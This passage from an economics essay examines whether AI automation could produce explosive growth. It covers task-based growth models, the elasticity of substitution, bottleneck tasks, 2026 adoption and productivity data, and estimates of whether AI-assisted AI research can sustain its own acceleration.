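| 10% | 10 times, 13 years | 32 times, 19 years | 100 times, 25 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a σ below about 1/3 implausibly low. They rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, which run from 0.45 to 0.87. These estimates are only a rough guide, because they measure something different from the elasticity between tasks. History is another reason for caution, since with σ at 0.5, an automated share of 81% would have raised American output 28-fold, more than the whole recorded increase since 1800. Either σ is lower than that, or the older machines were far from unlimited, or something else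 held growth back.

They trust this argument less than their others, which rest on AI as a workforce that can keep growing, for several reasons. If machines only ever did nine times as much of each automated task as people do, the gain couldn't be much more than tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so companies would need to make far more chips before AI could greatly increase the amount of work done. They also have no good estimate of f and see no obvious reason why it should be below 25%. Finally, the change might take so long that growth never becomes explosive.

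Some of the delay would come from building factories, power stations and other physical things. They point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. Doubling that top rate would meet their definition, and they don't think doing so is too far beyond experience, since AI could help with the building.

They also think slow technical progress is unlikely to prevent an explosion. They put the slowest plausible transition at 30 to 40 years from when AI noticeably affects the economy. Even a steady pace of automation would make growth accelerate. If machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks every year, the first point raises output by about 1% on Davidson's formula, while the point that takes the human share from 11% to 10% raises it by 10%. By then all the workers are crowded into the last 11% of tasks, so automating one more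 point frees about 9% of them instead of 1%. A forecaster who looked only at the early years would therefore underestimate what the same pace would do later. This assumes machines can keep taking over the harder tasks at the same pace.

### The pace in 2026

AI has improved quickly, at least on tests. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic job tasks, shortly after the test came out. AI's effect on the economy was still small.

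One of Epoch's researchers then tried to hand three of the job's tasks to the AI agents of the time. One agent rebuilt the website for an economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. Another wrote an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. A third copied an article to a publishing site and made up the footnotes. The researcher expected AI to reach an even chance of succeeding at each task between late 2027 and early 2029. Newer systems may already do better, but the exercise shows how AI can match experts on a tidy test and still fail to take over the work.

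Surveys of businesses show fairly rapid adoption of AI but much less change in the work itself. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of US Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of American businesses using AI at 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. If that pace continued, every firm would be using AI within about ten years, whereas tractors took almost seventy years to replace farm horses. Adoption is much higher among large firms, at 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees, according to a chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Neither series goes back far, because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 and has since reworded it again.

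A firm counts as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or helps one clerk write emails. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, much more than in the Census data, probably because the two surveys used different questions and covered different kinds of firms. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

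Small businesses report a similar gap. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 businesses that had been through its training programme. Of these, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. The owners had chosen to join the programme, so small firms in general are probably further behind.

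The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. By Davidson's formula, that gain corresponds to automating about 1.4% of tasks, or a little under 0.5% a year. That is slower than the 0.7% a year estimated for American work since 1800. The conversion is rough, and executives may be bad at predicting a technology changing this fast, but they clearly aren't planning for most tasks to be automated within a decade.

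National productivity figures are slightly more encouraging. U.S. output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualized rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, but this figure is preliminary, and the previous quarter's rate was 2.1%. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

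Those figures allow a rough check on how much work AI has taken over. If AI caused the entire increase from 1.5% to 2.2%, it would have raised output per hour by nearly 5% by the third quarter of 2026, which on Davidson's formula means automating less than 5% of tasks. The real share is probably smaller, since faster growth began before most firms had any use for AI. It could be larger if displaced workers haven't yet found other productive work or if something else was holding productivity down. But AI is almost certainly still used for well below 20% of American tasks.

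### Davidson's intervals

In 2023, Davidson expected the use of AI to lag behind its abilities. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do 100%, and about ten years to go from being used for 20% to being used for over 95%. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave an 80% chance that the rise in ability would take less than ten years, assuming that AI reaches 100% by 2100. He expected this rise to be fast partly because AI would help with AI research, which shortened it by a factor of about 2.5 in his simulations.

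He expected use to take longer partly because people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions. But he also saw ways AI could spread faster. Developers might keep their best systems for their own research and then release much more capable ones all at once, and those systems might be good at persuading regulators to allow them.

Slow adoption in 2026 doesn't refute either forecast, because both intervals begin when AI reaches 20%, and nobody has shown that AI could readily automate that share of the tasks of 2020. The evidence so far supports his view that use would lag behind ability. It gives little support to the idea that use will then rise from 20% to 95% in ten years, because no such rise has begun.

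Growth would be dramatic even over that slower interval. Raising the automated share from 20% to 95% cuts the tasks left to people from 80% to 5%. By Davidson's formula, that is a 16-fold gain in output, or about 32% a year over ten years. The true figure would be lower if shortages of buildings and equipment held output back. If use took sixty years to spread, the same formula would give less than 5% a year.

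A milestone such as "AI will do 90% of the tasks of 2025" needs an interval as well as a baseline year. The forecaster should give one date for 20% and another for 90%, both measured on the same basket of tasks. The implied growth is about 23% a year if the dates are ten years apart and 3.5% if they are sixty years apart.

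## Most tasks against all tasks

Growth could also break with the past if machines took over every task that people do, not just most of them. As long as a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit output, however well machines do the rest. A *bottleneck task*, which economists also call a "weak link", is an essential task still done by human labour, which improves slowly.

Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoff Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so a machine that reads them can make a radiologist's time on the other parts more valuable. Jones thinks wages in such a job could rise even after machines take over 75% of its tasks. He is less hopeful about Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

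### The ceiling on output

Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, and let y be the amount of a task that people or machines do. Total output Y is then a kind of average over all the tasks:

Y = [average of y^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

This is a simplified form of the production function that Jones and Tonetti use, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below one, output falls to zero if part of the work goes undone, and it stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

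At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y. The earlier economy has ten tasks and 100 workers. If the original amount of each task is set at 1, output is also 1. When machines take over nine tasks and supply unlimited amounts of them, 1/y falls to zero for those nine. The tenth task stays at 1, so the average of 1/y falls to 0.1 and output rises to 10.

Then the 90 displaced workers move to the tenth task and do ten times as much of it. Its 1/y falls to 0.1, the average falls to 0.01, and output reaches 100.

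The same steps lead to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for any automated share s. The automated tasks drop out of the average, and each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much labour. So

gain in output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The first factor is the gain from having the automated tasks in abundance, and the second comes from moving workers to the remaining tasks.

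| Automated share | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ is close to zero, abundance adds nothing and the gain comes only from workers moving, as in Davidson's tenfold gain. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces this case to Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors.

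These are upper limits on what automation can add, and real machines would add less. In the ten-task example with σ at 0.5, output would rise about 53-fold if machines supplied 100 units of each automated task, and tenfold if they supplied only ten.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate much lower ceilings, because they don't count what displaced workers could produce in other tasks. They suppose that machines could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by only 18%. But in their example, that work now occupies half of all labour. If those workers moved to the tasks still done by people and doubled the labour there, output would rise by about 48% under the same production function.

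For software, moving workers would make much less difference because the sector is small. It accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. AI that writes code extremely well could therefore have a small effect on total output until it also helps with the work that surrounds the code.

American income per person has risen roughly 22-fold since 1800. For an automated share of 81%, the formula gives a ceiling of about 5-fold with σ close to zero, 11-fold at 0.3 and 28-fold at 0.5, so the actual rise falls within that range. This shows only that the ceilings are on a plausible scale, because machines were not the only source of growth and a suitable σ can match almost any total.

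### Steady growth from steady automation

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draws on a 2019 paper of the same title, which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. One result in the 2019 paper is that growth can stay constant while the automated share of tasks climbs towards 100%. This requires machines to take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year.

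Call that fraction x. The share of tasks left to people shrinks by x every year, so the ceiling formula gives

yearly growth ≈ x ÷ (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2% a year. The automated share of tasks reaches 50% after about 50 years, 90% after about 165 years and 99% after about 330 years. Growth stays at 2% throughout, so an economist could not tell from the growth figures that any of these milestones had passed.

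Machines take over fewer tasks each year. In the first year they take over 1.4% of the original tasks, but once people have only a tenth of the tasks left, machines take over 0.14% of the original tasks a year. By then each remaining task employs ten times as many people, so automating it frees ten times as many workers, and the total number freed each year stays the same. Clancy's explanation of steady growth relies on a similar balance in the work of inventing.

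If machines instead took over 1.4% of the original tasks every year, they would finish the list in about 71 years, and growth would speed up as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether machines will take over a fixed share of the original tasks each year or a fixed share of the tasks that remain. The 2019 paper also allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

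### American business since 1950

Jones and Tonetti test a richer version of this model on American data. Their latest full draft, from March 2026, uses official figures on output, productivity and payments to workers and capital. The figures cover private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers, motor vehicles, retail and publishing, which includes software.

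No official statistics record what share of tasks machines performed. The economists Jones and Tonetti considered paying research assistants to search the literature, but instead used Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI. It listed 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at various dates. Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates.

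| Year | Share of business tasks done by machines |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. The final 81% matches the middle estimate for American work of 1800, excluding housework, but this is a coincidence because Jones and Tonetti use a different list of tasks and weight all tasks equally.

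They also assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. Their reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking. Work that people find hard takes a lot of labour, so firms gain most by automating it. They haven't tested this assumption but suggest that later research could.

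With σ at 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year should raise labour productivity by 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Growth in the official data, adjusted for labour's share of income, is 2.3%. That leaves −0.1% a year for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do their own tasks.

The next step concerns total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and extra equipment don't explain. It grew by 1.2% a year, and capital received 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti use the formula

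productivity growth = improvement on all tasks + capital's share × extra improvement of machines

or, with their figures, 1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines therefore got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs.

In this model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing by itself, because a firm switches as soon as the two cost the same. The gain comes from the machine's later improvement. If the machine improves by 3.6% a year while the worker would not have improved, it is twice as good after twenty years.

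Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving at their actual pace. Productivity growth in private business after 1950 would have been at least 87% lower, a loss of about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%, because improving machines would have kept lowering the cost of a fixed set of tasks.

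This changes what the record of steady growth means for the critic. Machines went from doing a third of business tasks to doing four fifths without speeding up growth, but on this account growth would nearly have stopped without them. The account also quantifies Jones's suggestion that great inventions kept growth from slowing.

The share of growth attributed to automation depends on the question, though. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Counting only the moment when a task switches from labor to machines gives zero. In farming, freezing automation in 1950 would remove only 28% of productivity growth.

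It also depends on uncertain inputs. With σ at 0.1, the loss for private business falls from 87% to 57%. With σ at 0.5, it rises to 134%, so productivity would have shrunk. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, machines' extra improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the case for crediting them with most of the growth would no longer hold.

### Two simulations

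Jones and Tonetti also project future growth, letting automation speed up invention as well as production. In their slow simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, according to the introduction, although a chart in the same draft seems to show growth reaching that rate around 2060. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

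In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the date only marks when the equations stop describing a real economy. Recent American productivity growth of about 2% a year suggests that the country has not started on this path.

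Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so nobody could tell from today's growth figures which ending to expect. Later the paths separate completely. Growth explodes if machines take over every task, and falls to 0.5% a year if people keep 3%, because 0.5% is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

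The results have moved with each revision.

| Result | January 2026 draft | March 2026 draft | May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | essentially all | 87% | – |
| Slow simulation: extra income in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Slow simulation: extra income in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Fast simulation: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the March summary, Jones and Tonetti dropped their January claim that growth reaches 5% a year in every scenario, and added the fast simulation. The May slides are by Jones alone and give only the main results.

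The distant future in the slow simulation is even less certain. Jones and Tonetti use the symbol Φ for how strongly growth feeds on itself, as higher output pays for research that improves machines. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, growth explodes unless some tasks always need people. Their approximate formula is

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

where 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. Their full calculation puts Φ at 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. Even 0.95 implies that growth would settle at 19% a year, although the economy would take a very long time to get there.

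Small changes in x make a large difference. If machines take over 1.5% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7%, the approximate formula gives a Φ of about 0.88 and long-run growth of about 7%. At 2%, Φ is about 1.1 and growth eventually explodes. An AI tool's estimates of past automation can't be accurate enough to determine which of these is right.

### A list of tasks fixed in advance

The automated shares also depend on which tasks are on the list. For motor vehicles, Jones and Tonetti told Deep Research to include only tasks that were part of making cars both in 1950 and today. As with tilling the soil, they count a task as the same one even if the method has changed.

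That is a choice of baseline, although the two economists don't present it as one. The list leaves out old tasks that machines made unnecessary, which lowers the measured share. It also leaves out work that appeared after 1950, such as running a carmaker's website. If people do most of that newer work, 81% overstates the share of businesses' current work that is automated.

The choice affects the simulations too. In the model, full automation means that machines do every task on a fixed list. If people keep finding new work that the economy comes to depend on, new bottleneck tasks will replace the old ones, and the explosion may come later or never. New work might equally go straight to machines, in which case fixing the list would have little effect on the results.

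### Disputes about the last tasks

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but rejects its dates. In July 2026 he wrote that he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presents. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to another. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, so they could show little of the effect.

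Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will do for at least several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. He thinks ordinary hardware engineering now holds robots back more than software does. He says this disagreement about robots probably explains nearly all of the gap between his forecast and theirs.

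He also claims that σ stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are not human labour, which seems too strong. He expects energy and similar limits to hold back growth after 2030, and a shortage of electricity enters the production function the same way as a shortage of electricians. If power stations can expand by only 10% a year and little else can replace electricity, output can't grow by 30% a year for long. He is right that energy supply may grow much faster than the human workforce, so it would limit growth less than labour would.

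Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's assumption that a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, because inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever holds production back. The history of cotton partly supports him. Inventors mechanized spinning, which had occupied up to ten people for each weaver, but the bottleneck then moved to weaving. Working on bottlenecks removes each one sooner, but whether growth explodes still depends on the last one.

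Coey also objects that in the model, either a machine or a person does each task, and a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. Many people now use AI to help with work they still do themselves. If such help let people improve at bottleneck tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, long-run growth with 3% of tasks reserved for people would also be about 2%, and the permanent bottlenecks would limit growth much less.

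Coey adds that numbers fitted to the last forty years or more may not hold if AI changes how research works. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building them into a model.

Economists also disagree about σ. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labour, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these as upper limits, because firms automate new tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than individual tasks are. Even 0.3 is slightly below the range that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible. McCluskey cites 0.2, so Jones and Tonetti have apparently lowered their value since March. With 90% of tasks automated, lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the ceiling from 27 times to about 18.

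Computers provide some evidence that σ is below one. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. As Jones points out, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. But this evidence covers only one kind of machine, and AI may be better than earlier software at making that decision.

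The automated shares may be the weakest part of the study. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In the carmaking instructions printed in the March draft, they also told ChatGPT to consider the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, which looks like a leftover from the farming version. The mistake may not have affected the answers, but nobody has yet checked the estimates against an independent historical survey.

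Weak links might also help explain why large gains on single tasks take time to appear in national statistics. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally reported that gains found in studies of individual jobs were not yet visible in the national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data. His new view is still compatible with weak links, which make the total gain smaller than the gain on each automated task but don't eliminate it.

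### What a 50%, 90% or 99% milestone would imply

Some forecasters who expect rapid change already define their milestone as nearly full automation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, centered his 2021 forecast on AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thereby concedes much of the critic's point, because an AI that automated only most of those activities would not meet his definition.

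Automating 50% of today's tasks could not by itself bring explosive growth by Besiroglu's standard, which requires the growth to last at least a decade. With σ at 0.3, it would multiply output by at most 2.7, enough for about five years of growth at 20% a year. Even with σ at 0.5, growth at that rate would last less than eight years. Explosive growth at 50% automation would therefore require something else, such as faster invention.

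Explosive growth becomes possible once 90% of tasks are automated. The ceiling of 27 times would allow 20% growth for about eighteen years, provided that machines supplied almost unlimited amounts of the automated work and displaced workers found jobs in the rest. But an economy could also reach 90% over 165 years of steady 2% growth. Since the milestone is compatible with both outcomes, we can't use the history of the tasks of 1800 to rule out the faster one.

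A 99% share would allow about 36 years of growth at 20%. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the last 1% of tasks, unless machines took over those too. As machine output became almost free, nearly all income would go to the people doing that last 1%, and a new basket weighted by current income would consist almost entirely of their tasks.

Human labour stops limiting output only when 100% of tasks are automated. Output would then depend on how fast machines could build more machines, and on how much energy, land and metal were available.

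## Whether AI differs from looms and tractors

AI could be a different kind of machine even if it spread no faster than tractors did. Workers who lost a task to a loom or a tractor could move to work that machines couldn't do, but AI might be able to do the new work too. Unlike looms, AI systems also already do part of the work of improving their own technology.

### Where displaced workers went

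Much of the work that people moved to was new. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and three other economists traced job titles through American census records and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. That probably overstates how much of the work was new, because a new title can cover old tasks. A web designer arranges words and pictures on a page, as printers did long before 1940.

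In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the tasks of each American occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely those descriptions matched the patents of the time. Occupations whose tasks resembled many new patents usually shrank relative to other occupations.

The losses were smaller when the inventions affected only a few of an occupation's tasks, because workers could spend more time on the rest. For example, automatic telephone switching took over nearly everything an operator did, while software that fills in expense reports gives an economist more time for economics. Industries with more relevant patents also tended to employ more people overall.

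The type of task mattered too. Inventions that resembled manual tasks were followed by falling employment throughout the period. Those that resembled cognitive tasks were associated with rising employment until about the 1960s and falling employment afterwards. People who left fields and workshops could therefore find growing demand for mental work, but computers have been making that move harder for decades. Inventions that resembled tasks involving other people had no clear effect.

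Schmidt and his co-authors expect AI to partly reverse the old pattern, shifting demand towards lower-paid jobs whose workers are less educated and more often men. Workers could still move into other jobs under this forecast, but only because it assumes that AI mainly replaces cognitive work, so capable robots would undermine it. The study also compares occupations with one another, so it can't show whether AI will reduce the total amount of work for people. Its results don't hold for 1880–1920, possibly because the census changed how it defined occupations.

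### Work that machines can learn

New work helped displaced workers because machines were bad at it. A loom could not learn to connect telephone calls, so telephone companies had to hire people. Automatic switches took decades to replace most of them.

An AI system that could learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person would remove that delay, and a firm might never hire anyone for it. Besiroglu accepts that people could, in principle, find a new task each time AI took over an old one, but he sees no reason to expect a "convenient gap" for people once AI can do almost everything else. His argument depends on AI learning new tasks quickly, because if developers had to spend years collecting data for each one, people would still have the new work to themselves for a while.

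AI could take the new work by being cheaper than people, even if it were no better at it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that hardware able to match the computing rate of a human brain cost about $15,000. If the hardware lasted five years and AI used it as efficiently as a brain, the equivalent of a worker would cost about $3,000 a year plus electricity. Firms would have little reason to pay a person much more for the same work. Nobody knows the brain's computing rate precisely, and a rush to buy chips would push up their price. Still, the example shows how people could keep finding tasks to do but earn too little to live on.

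### What happened to working horses

Something similar happened to horses. The first farm machines made horses more useful, because binders and gang ploughs needed horses to pull them. Then tractors and lorries took over the pulling, and no new work appeared that horses could do better than motors. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

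A long period in which machines made workers more valuable is weak evidence of how a machine that can do everything those workers do would affect them. A horse dealer in 1900 could have looked back on decades of mechanization and concluded that machines create work for horses. The critic risks making the same mistake about people.

But people are much harder to replace than horses. Horses mainly provided pulling power, so one type of engine could replace them, whereas AI would have to match people at thousands of kinds of work. People can also choose to pay for human work. Clancy notes that audiences still go to concerts when they could listen to recordings, and that people may insist on human decision-makers in politics and the courts. Finally, people can own machines and vote for taxes on them, so they could have an income even if their labour was worth very little.

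The replacement of horses is also poor evidence about how AI would affect growth. It did not cause explosive growth, but people still had to drive the tractors and do nearly all the other work. If machines replaced people as completely as they replaced horses, human labour would no longer limit output.

### Tasks that nobody does yet

New tasks, which a fixed basket leaves out, are also a problem for Davidson's forecast. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he sees some force in the objection that AI able to do every cognitive task of 2020 might not be able to do those that people invent later.

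Davidson replies that an apparently new task is often a new use of an old task that machines still can't do. Suppose many people in 2035 earn their living by checking contracts drafted by AI. People already checked contracts in 2020, so the new job makes an old task more important. Davidson's model allows for this, because tasks that still need people count for more as automated tasks become plentiful. If he expected many such jobs, he would make tasks in the model harder to substitute for one another and require AI to master the new tasks before he counted it as able to do everything.

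Davidson likes this reply but calls it a "dodge". He worries that treating the list of tasks as fixed is misleading and may cause other problems. He also admits that the objection makes the percentage of tasks AI can perform "less useful and meaningful".

He gives the opposite reply to the objection that AI will make entirely new kinds of work possible. He says the model can then treat the new work as extra output from tasks that AI already does. Which reply applies depends on whether AI can do the new task, and that is the point in dispute. The two replies help keep the model consistent, but they aren't evidence about who will do the new work of 2035.

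### How AI could speed up its own improvement

A power loom made cloth, but people had to work out how to build a better loom. AI can help develop better AI, but this is a difference of degree, since machine tools also helped people make better machine tools. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how strong the feedback is. They look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

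Older technologies apparently didn't have feedback this strong, because each advance made the next one harder. Suppose inventors double a machine's efficiency, and the same researchers can then add 40% more efficiency each year than before. Because the starting level has doubled, the yearly percentage improvement is 30% lower (1.4 / 2 = 0.7). Studies have found these diminishing returns in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress required more and more research.

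AI adds another source of feedback. Better algorithms make AI more capable without more computing power, and more capable AI can do more of the research that produces better algorithms. Cunningham and his co-authors measure this loop by multiplying three numbers:

strength of the loop = a × b × c

Here a is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, b is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms improve by 1%.

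If the strength is 0.5, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. If the strength is above 1, each improvement is larger than the one before, and progress accelerates. Fully automating research would not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

This loop shortens the transition in Davidson's simulations. In the central one, AI takes 5 years to go from 20% of economic tasks to 100%, instead of the 14 it would take without the loop.

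Erdil and Besiroglu describe a wider loop across the whole economy. If AI could replace workers everywhere, companies could build more AI workers the way they build machines. Doubling both would double output and research effort. On their figures, the extra research would eventually raise productivity by about 25%, so output would rise 2.5-fold, enough to more than double both again. Land, energy and other limits could interrupt this loop. Besiroglu thinks electricity and computers never started it because they could not fully replace people, and people can't multiply as fast as machines.

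### The evidence in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction. Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

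The rise is fast, but Anthropic based the index on its internal records, and its own models made the ratings. The index also tracks who does the work and doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

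Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They roughly calculated that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

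The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it launched its coding agent. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is roughly fourfold. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.6, so it would speed up progress but could not sustain an acceleration by itself.

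The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and his co-authors acknowledge. People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, raises the same problem about an earlier Anthropic survey in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). If Claude had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point.

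The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. The paper cites another estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic would then be above it if the fourfold claim were true and below it if productivity had only doubled. So the conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself seems reasonable, but the margin could be small.

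The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was beating human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that outsiders can't easily check because most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

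Other parts of AI research could still hold progress back. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. An AI that has ideas ten times as fast may still have to wait for computers to test them. Progress can also stall if AI improves only some algorithms. If two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, nearly eliminating the computing power one of them needs cuts the total by only about half.

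### Books, calculators and computers

Clancy doubts that automating research is new. People had to meet to pass on knowledge until books let an author teach any number of readers. Calculators and computers later took over researchers' arithmetic. All these inventions automated part of discovery, yet growth stayed steady. Clancy grants that AI might be different because it can create ideas, as people do, but he isn't sure the difference will matter much in practice.

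The record of AI research gives him some support. Algorithms have improved quickly, but the leading companies' staff have also been growing two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. We would expect an older technology to progress rapidly too if the effort behind it grew that fast. AI would clearly differ from older technologies if its progress kept speeding up after the number of researchers and chips had stopped growing.

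However, people still had to choose which sums these machines did, as in Jones's example of the matrix. The comparisons of research decisions suggest that AI is starting to make such choices, though choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project. If AI could also choose the project, the history of calculators would be a poor guide to what came next.

Even then, AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so. Cunningham and his co-authors think this is the more likely form of acceleration in the near term, because AI can improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster or proving a theorem. It is harder to score quickly and reliably how well someone has nursed a patient or rewired an old house. AI could therefore improve its own algorithms quickly while people still did most of the work in hospitals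 and on building sites.
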